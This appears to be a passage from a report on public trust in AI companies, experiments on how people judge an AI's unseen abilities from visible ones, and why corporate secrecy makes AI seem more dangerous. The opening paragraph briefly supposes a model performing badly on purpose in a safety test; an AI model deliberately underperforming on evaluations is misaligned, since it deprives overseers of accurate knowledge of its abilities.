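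Many people think of AI as a tool that does what it is told, which is another reason to doubt that this suspicion is widespread. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Anyone who believes this should blame a person, not the model, if the model performs badly on purpose in a safety test. Only 25.6% thought these systems could distinguish true from false, and only 24.5% thought they were transparent about how they produce their output. But people can think AI is often wrong and opaque without thinking it has plans of its own.

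### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. A researcher had recently resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which may have increased distrust. But distrust was already high in August, when Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported on an American poll about individual executives. In that poll, 65% distrusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the lowest share for any executive, and 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, the highest. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

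Probably fewer than three-quarters of Americans have a considered opinion of Dario Amodei. Laughlin reports that in March and April 2026, 73% of adults had no opinion about whether they trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, while about 17% trusted it and 9% did not. Anthropic became better known over the summer, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Many people who know little about an AI company probably say they distrust its chief executive because they distrust technology executives, or rich and powerful people, in general.

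Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom YouGov recruited from its opt-in panel in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic had an interest in the results, because it used the survey to draw attention to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. But it had little to gain from exaggerating distrust of AI companies, and pollsters with no stake in the matter have found similar results.

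| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% AI companies, 20% federal government, 43% independent experts |
| Laughlin, March–April 2026 | Trust in OpenAI to do the right thing | 32% a lot or some, 23% not much or not at all, 44% no opinion |
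| Laughlin, May 2026 | Trust to use AI responsibly (share who trust minus share who don't) | AI companies −14, federal government −28 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards | 24% AI companies, 62% federal government |

More people trust OpenAI than distrust it, yet three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. AI companies rank below the federal government in Anthropic's survey and above it in Morning Consult's. These results probably differ because the pollsters asked about different kinds of trust and gave people different chances to say that they had no opinion. People are much more willing to trust a company to use AI responsibly, which concerns its own conduct, than to let it make decisions about how AI is developed, which gives it power over everyone else.

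Earlier surveys fit this explanation. GovAI (2019), a report by a research centre on AI governance, found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in August 2023, 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Executives who regulate AI would be writing the rules for their own businesses, and many people who are content for a company to manage its technology would object to that. The two results therefore don't show that ChatGPT destroyed the public's trust in these companies.

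In Anthropic's survey, 71% of respondents wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. CBS News likewise found that most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. People seem to prefer a regulator they don't trust much to leaving the companies alone.

Morning Consult has asked some of its questions repeatedly, and the answers show trust in AI falling. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) fell from about 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of people using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. People evidently don't need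 to trust AI to use it, so widespread use doesn't show that the public trusts it.

Net trust in ChatGPT is 11 points in Britain, 18 in America, 20 in France and 22 in Germany, but over 70 in India and Nigeria. In the year to April 2026, it rose by almost five points in Britain and fell slightly in America. Within Britain, net trust is 26 among people aged 30 to 44 and below zero among those aged 65 and over.

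### Trust in AI scientists

People who distrust companies may still listen to scientists. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study that Dror Walter and three colleagues published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025. They surveyed a national probability sample of American adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using five dimensions:

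- credibility, which concerns whether scientists are competent and honest
- prudence, which concerns whether they take care to avoid unintended consequences
- unbiasedness, which concerns whether they keep their own interests and politics out of their work
- self-correction, which concerns whether they find and fix their mistakes
- benefit, which concerns whether their work helps the public

Respondents rated AI scientists lower than both climate scientists and scientists in general. The main reason was a perceived lack of prudence, because respondents thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

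The public trusts climate scientists more than AI scientists, perhaps because climate scientists mostly study a danger that other people are causing, while AI scientists often build the technology that people are worried about. An oil company can be reckless without anyone blaming climate scientists, but when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, it is natural to ask why its makers weren't more careful.

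Walter and his colleagues also considered whether people were wary of AI scientists merely because AI was new. If so, opinions should have improved as people got used to it, but they did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. However, a year is short, and AI changed so much in that time that people may have been judging something new in both surveys. The researchers found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI science than about climate science or science in general. Walter said that AI had not become a partisan issue in America, "at least not yet". By spring 2026, the parties differed at least about AI companies, with Morning Consult finding net trust in leading AI brands at 19 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats.

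Low marks for prudence may make AI scientists' warnings about their own work easier to believe than their reassurances. A passenger who thinks a driver is reckless will readily believe him when he says the car is going too fast, but will be much less convinced when he says everything is under control. A warning may also lower people's opinion of AI scientists further, since it amounts to an admission that the field is doing something dangerous.

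People may doubt the honesty, as well as the prudence, of a scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone but keeps building it. They may suspect that the scientist doesn't really believe the warning and is using it to advertise how powerful the product is. Trust may also depend on who employs the scientist. In Anthropic's survey, nearly three times as many people trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Many of the best-known scientists who warn about AI have worked for AI companies, and the public may not agree on whether they count as independent.

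### Why distrust does not show that people suspect concealment

Not all of the 74% who have little or no trust in AI leaders think those leaders are hiding something. Many of the reasons people give for disliking AI companies concern things the companies do openly. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, 39% agreed that people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation, 38% that the products threatened jobs, and 31% that the companies put profit above the public good. A company that published every test result and gave everyone access to its best model would still face these complaints.

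Other people think that the companies are honest but should not have so much power, just as a patient may believe a drug company's label and still want a regulator to decide which drugs it can sell. In an AIPI survey, 65% chose compulsory government review of advanced models before release, and 22% chose voluntary review. Compulsory review would appeal both to people who think that companies conceal dangers and to people who think that they make honest mistakes.

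People also distrust other industries, some of them more than AI. Morning Consult compared 198 categories of brands by the average share of people who distrust them, after adjusting for how well known the brands are. AI had the tenth-highest level of distrust, at 25.5%, while tobacco had the highest, at 32.2%, and dating apps and ticket sellers were both above 28%. People can distrust a company without suspecting that it is hiding something dangerous. They distrust ticket sellers, for example, because of fees that appear on the bill.

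Net trust in ChatGPT is 3 points in Canada and 80 in Nigeria, even though people in both countries can use the same ChatGPT and OpenAI has the same unreleased models regardless of where they live. So if Canadians are more suspicious of hidden AI, the reason isn't that OpenAI is hiding more from them.

A survey of trust would also miss anyone who trusts OpenAI and still assumes that it has a better model in reserve.

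Distrust probably makes people readier to believe that a company is hiding something dangerous, since they already expect it to be dishonest. To measure how strong that connection is, pollsters would have to ask the same people both whether they trust AI companies and what they think the companies are hiding, rather than ask in separate surveys. If half of those who distrust AI leaders suspected them of hiding a dangerous model, that would be 37% of American adults, and if only a tenth did, it would be about 7%. The existing surveys are compatible with either figure.

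## Experiments on how people judge unseen abilities from visible ones

A person who hears a chatbot explain a legal contract may worry that it could also help someone make a weapon. That person has inferred from the chatbot's success at one hard task that it can do another, which is the first step towards suspecting a hidden danger. Since 2023, computer scientists and economists have studied this kind of inference by showing people some of an AI's results and asking how it would do on other tasks. Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now out of date, but the findings about how people reason should last longer.

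### A worked example

How strongly a visible ability should count as evidence of an unseen one depends on how closely the two are connected. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system can do a dangerous task, such as planning an attack on a power grid. She then has a fluent conversation with it. She believes that 90% of systems that can do the task could converse this well, as could 30% of those that can't.

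Suppose 10 out of 100 AI systems can do a dangerous task, and 9 of those 10 are fluent. Of the 90 that can't do it, 27 are also fluent. Someone who talks to a fluent system should then raise her estimate that it can do the task from 10% to 25%, because 9 of the 36 fluent systems can.

If she believes instead that 80% of the harmless systems could converse this well, 72 of them would be fluent rather than 27. Dangerous systems would then make up 9 of the 81 fluent ones, so her estimate should rise to just 11%.

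This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Here it is 3 in the first case (0.9 divided by 0.3) and about 1.1 in the second (0.9 divided by 0.8). She started from the same 10% and had the same conversation both times, so the results differ only because she changed her assumption about how fluency and danger go together. She can't check that assumption by talking to the chatbot.

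### Expecting an AI's abilities to go together

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from January 2023 in which 203 American online workers answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each of 16 sets of 12 questions, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was an AI for half of them and a person for the rest. Two-thirds of the workers then learned the true scores.

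Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap but didn't close it. After all 16 sets, workers with a high-scoring partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points above the person, even though the researchers had matched the AI's results to the person's in every topic.

The workers learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities in different topics to be much more closely linked than a person's. After the first round, workers with a low-scoring AI lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, even though their first guesses for mathematics and video games had been too low.

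Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, which may be too harsh, because the workers were wrong about this AI partner but might have been right about a real program. The researchers chose a language model separately for each topic to match the human scores, so the partner did not have to be a single system, and its strengths followed a human pattern by design.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied inferences between much more varied tasks. They used the term "human generalization function" for the rule a person uses to predict how an AI will do on one question after seeing it answer another. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements,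 using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs were more likely to change it, and concentrated on those. The model predicted that people who see an AI get a chemistry question wrong will probably reconsider whether it can answer one on metabolism. It also predicted that seeing the AI correctly answer a question about a television comedy has little effect on what people expect of its arithmetic.

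So people seem to generalise from a single success only to tasks they see as related. Someone who sees a chatbot write a good poem is unlikely to conclude that it can design a poison, but a correct answer to a difficult chemistry question might well frighten them. The workers in the trivia experiment generalised more widely, perhaps because they saw a score on 12 questions, which is much better evidence of ability than one answer.

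*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people judge an AI that they use for unrelated tasks, as most chatbot users now do. The researchers gave 240 Americans a simulated assistant that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures. They set its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, varied the order of the tasks, and showed participants after every trial whether it had been right. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

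Temperament could explain part of this, since someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates in every task. But the assistant's actual accuracy in the earlier task also predicted the starting estimate in the next one, as long as the researchers left participants' own beliefs out of the calculation. Temperament can't explain that, because participants did the tasks in a random order. Some of what they learned about the assistant in one task carried over to another, though most did not.

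Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. The same researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that participants reported exactly the same estimate as before after 67.3% of trials. When they did change it, they moved by about 95% of the Bayesian amount on average. That figure overstates how fully they updated, because it excludes all the unchanged answers, some of which may conceal small changes of mind. Even so, the average of one half reflects a mix of two reactions rather than general caution, as people mostly ignored the latest result and occasionally revised their estimate a lot.

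Participants were more likely to revise their beliefs when the result was far from what they expected. If people respond to AI products in the same way, their beliefs may barely change over many small improvements and then shift sharply after one that surprises them.

The April 2023 Morning Consult poll provides a rough parallel outside the laboratory. About two-thirds of weekly users of AI tools thought the tools could become sentient, compared with just over a third of people who had never used one. However, the users may have expected more of AI before they began using it.

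### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People are more impressed by an AI that passes a law exam than by one that adds up a shopping bill, because passing a law exam is harder for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why judging ability this way works for people but can fail for machines.

Suppose a strong pupil solves 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 70% and 5%. The strong pupil is ten times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.3 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak pupil is three times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one. So a teacher learns most about a pupil's ability from successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones.

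The method depends on knowing which problems are hard for whoever is answering them. Dreyfuss and Raux think that people judge this for an AI partly by human standards, and express the difficulty they perceive as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0, a person correctly judges which tasks are hard for the AI. When λ is 1, the person assumes that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for humans.

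To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% of them right, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on the ones they found easy. They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest problems correctly and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

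Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem before predicting its answer to another, which was always hard. A success on a hard problem raised their confidence about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, according to the researchers' fitted slope. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified for this version of ChatGPT, because how hard a problem was for humans had almost no bearing on whether ChatGPT could solve it.

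Making the AI seem less human reduced the error. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. They would have earned most by giving the AI only the problems that people found hard. When the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it both easy and hard problems. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. The groups were small, but the result matters for chatbots, which companies design to converse like people. This manner may encourage users to assume that the AI has a humanlike set of abilities.

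An AI's danger depends on what it would choose to do as well as what it can do, and people misjudge its choices in a similar way. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. Participants who had 100 tokens to share with a stranger gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, 57% of participants cooperated. They put the AI's chance of cooperating at 51%, but it was 10%.

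GPT-4o was thus more generous than people expected in one problem and more ruthless in another. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the AI's. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI, so generous people expected it to be more generous. Those who had used AI more were no better at predicting its choices. Another 300 people predicted other humans' choices instead. They projected their own preferences about as strongly but were much more accurate, because the people they were predicting were like them.

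The size of these errors applies only to GPT-4o, and a newer model might make choices closer to what people expect. The projection could lead people to fear AI too little or too much. Someone who assumes that an AI shares ordinary people's reluctance to hurt others may be too reassured by its friendly conversation, while someone who thinks most people would abuse great power may expect a powerful AI to do the same.

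### Blunders and underestimates

Seeing an AI's abilities can make people more afraid of hidden ones, but seeing its mistakes should make them less afraid. If the chatbot in the worked example had failed to hold a simple conversation, the estimated chance that it was dangerous should have fallen from 10% to under 2%, assuming few harmless systems are fluent, or to about 5%, assuming most are. To be consistent, the people most alarmed by an AI's successes should also be the most reassured by its mistakes.

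People react more strongly to mistakes than to correct answers. Vafa and colleagues predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high for random questions because the researchers deliberately collected more of the question pairs that change beliefs. However, the participants' own answers show the same difference.

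Mistakes that no sensible person would make seem to put people off an AI more than other mistakes do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were on a related subject, such as where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were much further off, such as a recommendation for baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, yet 49% of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were highly useful, which means that many parents turned down a good product.

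*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that failures on easy tasks always hurt people's opinion of an AI more. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complicated ones (23 cents compared with 25).

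On a questionnaire, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than errors on complicated ones. People may express more surprise at an easy failure than they act on when money is at stake. Or the diagrams may not have differed enough in difficulty. The simplest had three boxes and the most complicated had seven, a much smaller gap than between primary-school and high-school mathematics.

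Some people underestimate AI even without seeing a blunder, as participants did with ChatGPT on hard mathematics. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped. They were not necessarily all underestimating it, since a person can think AI is overhyped and still judge its abilities accurately.

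Experience doesn't reliably correct people's errors. Qi and Wang also describe an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer, and afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the programmers' mistake suggests that people may learn little from using an AI when nobody shows them the results.

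### How sound the inference is now

Several of these experiments count it as an error to expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, which was a fair criticism when the systems were so uneven. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, once worked out a quantity in economics correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. By late 2026, individual frontier models lead in many fields at once, so someone who sees one solve a hard mathematics problem and guesses that it is also good at programming will usually be right.

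As Qi and Wang explain, AI models tend to improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. These changes usually improve many abilities together. Success in one field is therefore evidence that a model is large and well trained, which gives people good reason to think it is likely to be good in others.

Fluent conversation has become much weaker evidence that an AI system is dangerous. In 2022 very few systems could converse like ChatGPT, so fluency distinguished the most capable ones. Today even cheap models are fluent. In the worked example, the share of harmless systems that can hold a good conversation has risen from roughly 30% to nearly all, so a conversation should hardly change anyone's estimate of danger. Success at a task is stronger evidence when few other AI systems can match it, whether or not people find the task hard.

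Inferring unseen abilities from visible ones is also much more reliable for an AI's general level than for one particular task. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, a model may define "metaphor" correctly and then fail to recognise one. Dangerous tasks can also require abilities that a conversation doesn't test. A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads hasn't shown that it could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Finding flaws in software is much closer to hacking, so seeing an AI do it is a better reason to worry that the AI can hack.

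Visible behaviour can also understate an ability. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a user who is refused help with a weapon can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or was only trained to refuse. Testing a version without those refusals directly on the dangerous task would give much better evidence of its ability than impressive answers on other subjects.

People who rely on a general impression may also become too confident in the best models. Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but worst if they relied on it only when they were 99% sure. Scores at the stricter threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, where 1 would be a perfect match, so GPT-4 lost its advantage but was not much worse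 than the others.

### From the system shown to a system kept back

The experiments described so far measured beliefs about the AI that participants saw or read about, not about what a company's unreleased model could do. The tasks were also harmless, such as trivia, mathematics and travel planning. A person who suspects a hidden danger must also infer that another system exists and that it is stronger in some dangerous respect. People may infer this partly from a company's silence, which these researchers did not study.

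Several experiments have tested how people generalise from one AI to others. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in public services, and found that people generalise an AI's failures more broadly than a human's. Four later experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* had a similar result in other settings, apparently because people think that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants who had seen one AI act harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and they generalised more than when the wrongdoer was human.

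A scandal over one company's chatbot could therefore make people suspicious of systems they have never seen, including those of other companies. But these studies concern failures and wrongdoing, and an impressive success might not affect how people judge other systems in the same way. The belief that AI can't learn from its errors could explain why people expect another system to repeat a mistake, but not why they would expect it to be more powerful. Researchers could test the effect of success by showing half of a sample a striking success by a public model, then asking everyone what the same company's unreleased model can do.

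## Why secrecy makes a technology seem more powerful or more dangerous

People who believe a company has an unreleased model can't try it to see what it can do, so they may treat the secrecy itself as evidence that the model is powerful, dangerous or both. Psychologists and economists have studied how people draw conclusions from withheld information, but mostly in foreign policy, consumer goods and nuclear power. Applying their findings to hidden AI is therefore largely guesswork, although some fit it well.

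### Secret information seems better

The secrecy heuristic is the tendency to judge information better or more important because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested it using American foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. As Roggeveen (2013) explains in *Want your report to be read and believed?*, the State Department's paper supported intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and told others that the second had. Each paper was therefore "secret" for some readers and "public" for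 others, so its wording could not explain the result. Most people thought that whichever paper had been classified was more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' own article in The New York Times, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

In the third experiment, participants read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the officials who relied on it had made a wiser decision.

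*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports a small effect of secrecy, with an average rating of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. A difference of half a point might tip a close judgement, but it would hardly persuade anyone that an ordinary program was a superintelligence.

The heuristic is also often right. Richey lists three reasons the researchers gave for it. Secret information is sometimes better, such as a tip about a share price, which is worth money only while few people know it. People's own secrets tend to be things others would want to hear. And governments go to great trouble to protect secrets, which suggests the secrets are valuable. All three reasons could apply to AI companies, which keep some of their best models to themselves.

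The participants could read the secret documents, but people outside a company can't use its unreleased model, so the experiments apply most directly to leaks. If a newspaper obtains a company's internal test results, readers may find them more convincing than the same results in a published report. Nobody appears to have tested this with documents about AI or independently replicated the original experiments.

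People can value secret information and still dislike secrecy. In a survey experiment on diplomacy, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that respondents generally disliked secret talks. They objected less when the government said the talks involved sensitive information or were more likely to succeed in private, and more when it wanted to avoid criticism at home. If the same is true of AI, people will accept a company's silence about how its model hacks computers more readily than its silence about harm to children, because the second would look like an attempt to protect the company's reputation.

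Telling people that a claim is being suppressed seems to influence them less than telling them that a document was classified. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* describes an experiment on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified organisms, some of which were accompanied by accusations that the media, online platforms and governments were censoring them. The accusations generally had limited effects. Classification implies that an informed official thought the contents worth protecting, whereas anyone can claim to be censored.

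### What silence reveals when companies can prove their claims

Secrecy can also make a company look dangerous because people wonder why it isn't defending itself. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and may be vague but may not lie. If he says there are "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

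Suppose five companies each have an unreleased model, with one model at each danger level from 1 (the safest) to 5. The public knows this but doesn't know which company has which model. Each company can prove its level at no cost, cannot lie, and wants to seem as safe as possible.

If all five companies say nothing, people will assume that each has the average level, 3. Companies 1 and 2 are safer than that, so they gain by publishing their results. People then know that the remaining three average 4, which gives company 3 a reason to publish too.

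| Companies still silent | Their average danger level | Companies that gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | None |

Only company 5 has no reason to speak, so everyone can infer from its silence what its model is like. Economists call this process unravelling. It requires only a ban on lying and an audience that assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent, so it can happen even if companies aren't honourable and no law makes them publish. Grossman showed that it works even for a seller with no competitors, because buyers compare what the seller says with what he would have said if his product were better.

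If AI companies were in this position, people would be right to suspect the worst of any company that said little about its unreleased models. But in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, Dranove and Jin (2010) conclude that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice. There are several reasons to expect the same for AI.

Outsiders can't check how dangerous a model is as easily as they can count apples. Grossman limits his argument to claims that are easy to explain and verify, and gives "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" as an example of one that isn't. "Our model is safe" is a similar claim. A company can say it whether its model is safe or dangerous, so a company with a safe model gains little by saying it.

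Grossman's partial solution is a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but they can tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can take the place of proof. Buyers become suspicious of a seller who refuses to give one. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any damage its model causes. This might work for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

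Outside testers can also help. Dranove and Jin describe how American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical devices for a fee, which let makers of good devices distinguish themselves from worse competitors. But testers may have reasons to please the companies they test. The same review mentions that many people blamed credit rating agencies for the 2008 financial crisis because the agencies had rated firms as sound while seeming to ignore systemic risks.

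A company that could prove its model is safe might still not publish the proof, because it could help competitors copy the model or show attackers where it is weak. Suppose publishing would harm each of the five companies as much as being thought 1.75 levels more dangerous. Company 1 still publishes, since silence would make it seem two levels worse than it is. The other four then average 3.5. Publishing would improve company 2's image by only 1.5 levels, which is less than the harm, so it stays silent and so do the rest. Assuming that every silent company is at level 5 would therefore overestimate company 2's danger by three levels.

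Disclosure can cost a firm money even when publishing the information is free. In a model by the economist V. Joseph Hotz, better information makes customers more willing to switch between competing products. This forces firms to cut prices, so even a firm with a good product may prefer to keep customers uninformed.

A company may also be silent because it doesn't know the answer. It may not have tested, for example, whether its model can help design a virus. If the public can't tell whether a company doesn't know or is hiding something, its silence is weaker evidence of danger, though its ignorance might be worrying for other reasons.

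People may not be suspicious enough of silence to force others to disclose everything. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in pairs, in which one player had private information and could reveal it to the other or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing, unless they played repeatedly and learned the results. Players who withheld more did so because they expected the others to be trusting, and on average they were right.

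This result is compatible with the widespread distrust of AI companies, because those companies already have a reputation, whereas players in a laboratory have no history with each other. The game also draws players' attention to the missing information, but most people don't know which test results an AI company could have published, so they may not notice that any are missing. They also rarely get the repeated feedback that helped players become more sceptical, because years can pass before anyone learns what a company was keeping secret. Economists don't appear to have repeated the experiment with AI companies holding the information.

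### When a company gains by seeming dangerous

Both versions of the disclosure argument assume that companies want to look safe. AI companies also want to look capable, to attract customers, investors and staff. The two aims can conflict, since a model that can break into a bank's computers is probably also very good at programming.

Suppose the five companies cared only about investors, who took a high danger level to mean high capability. Companies 4 and 5 would publish first, followed by 3 and then 2, and only the safest and weakest model would remain secret. Silence would then be a sign that a company's model was weak. A real AI company has to satisfy both regulators and investors, so its silence could mean that its model is alarmingly strong or disappointingly weak.

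Secrecy can make a technology seem more powerful when an organization hints at what it is hiding. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), a study of foreign policy, argues that when officials reveal secrets selectively, for example by speaking to reporters anonymously, support for military action can increase because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Someone who hears that a company has a model too dangerous to release may likewise infer that it is very powerful, without seeing any results. Some critics therefore dismissed Anthropic's caution over Claude Mythos in 2026 as marketing.

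A company's claim that its model is dangerous is more believable when the company loses income by refusing to sell it, because a company that only wanted publicity would have less reason to accept the loss. But the company gives up very little if the model is too expensive to run for the public anyway. Outsiders would need to know how much the company could have earned to judge whether its caution was sincere, and companies don't usually publish that information.

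### Dread, the unknown and small events as signals

Secrecy could also make AI more frightening by making it harder to understand. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have studied why some hazards frighten people much more than others that kill as many. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe asking people to rate many hazards for overall risk and for characteristics such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether people can control the danger, and whether it could kill many people at once.

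Many of these ratings go together. People who rate a hazard as voluntary, for instance, also tend to rate it as controllable and well known. The researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related ratings to a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions appear again and again:

- dread, which is high for hazards that people find frightening, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic
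- unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood

Nuclear power scores high on both. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

Dread is the best predictor of how risky the public thinks a hazard is and how strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings follow average yearly deaths much more closely. When Slovic and colleagues asked ordinary people to estimate yearly deaths, the answers were fairly similar to the technical estimates, so wrong numbers don't fully explain the difference. People also included other things in "risk", such as the chance of a catastrophe and the threat to future generations. So if an expert says that AI has killed few people and a member of the public replies that it is very risky, both may be right in the sense they intend.

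*Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993), a reanalysis of some of the classic data, supports this. It found that people's ratings of a hazard's risk were related to the number of deaths expected from it, but their dread was not. A good safety record may therefore do little to calm someone who dreads a technology. People's risk ratings were also affected by the personal benefits they saw in a hazard. This could help AI companies, because hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful, but nobody outside a company benefits directly from a model they can't use.

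Secrecy is most likely to make a technology's risks seem unknown, since people can't observe or understand a hidden system. But dread affects people's judgements more, and many secrets cause no dread. For example, few people are frightened when phone makers hide their next models before announcing them. Secrecy probably adds most to the fear of a technology that people already think could cause a catastrophe.

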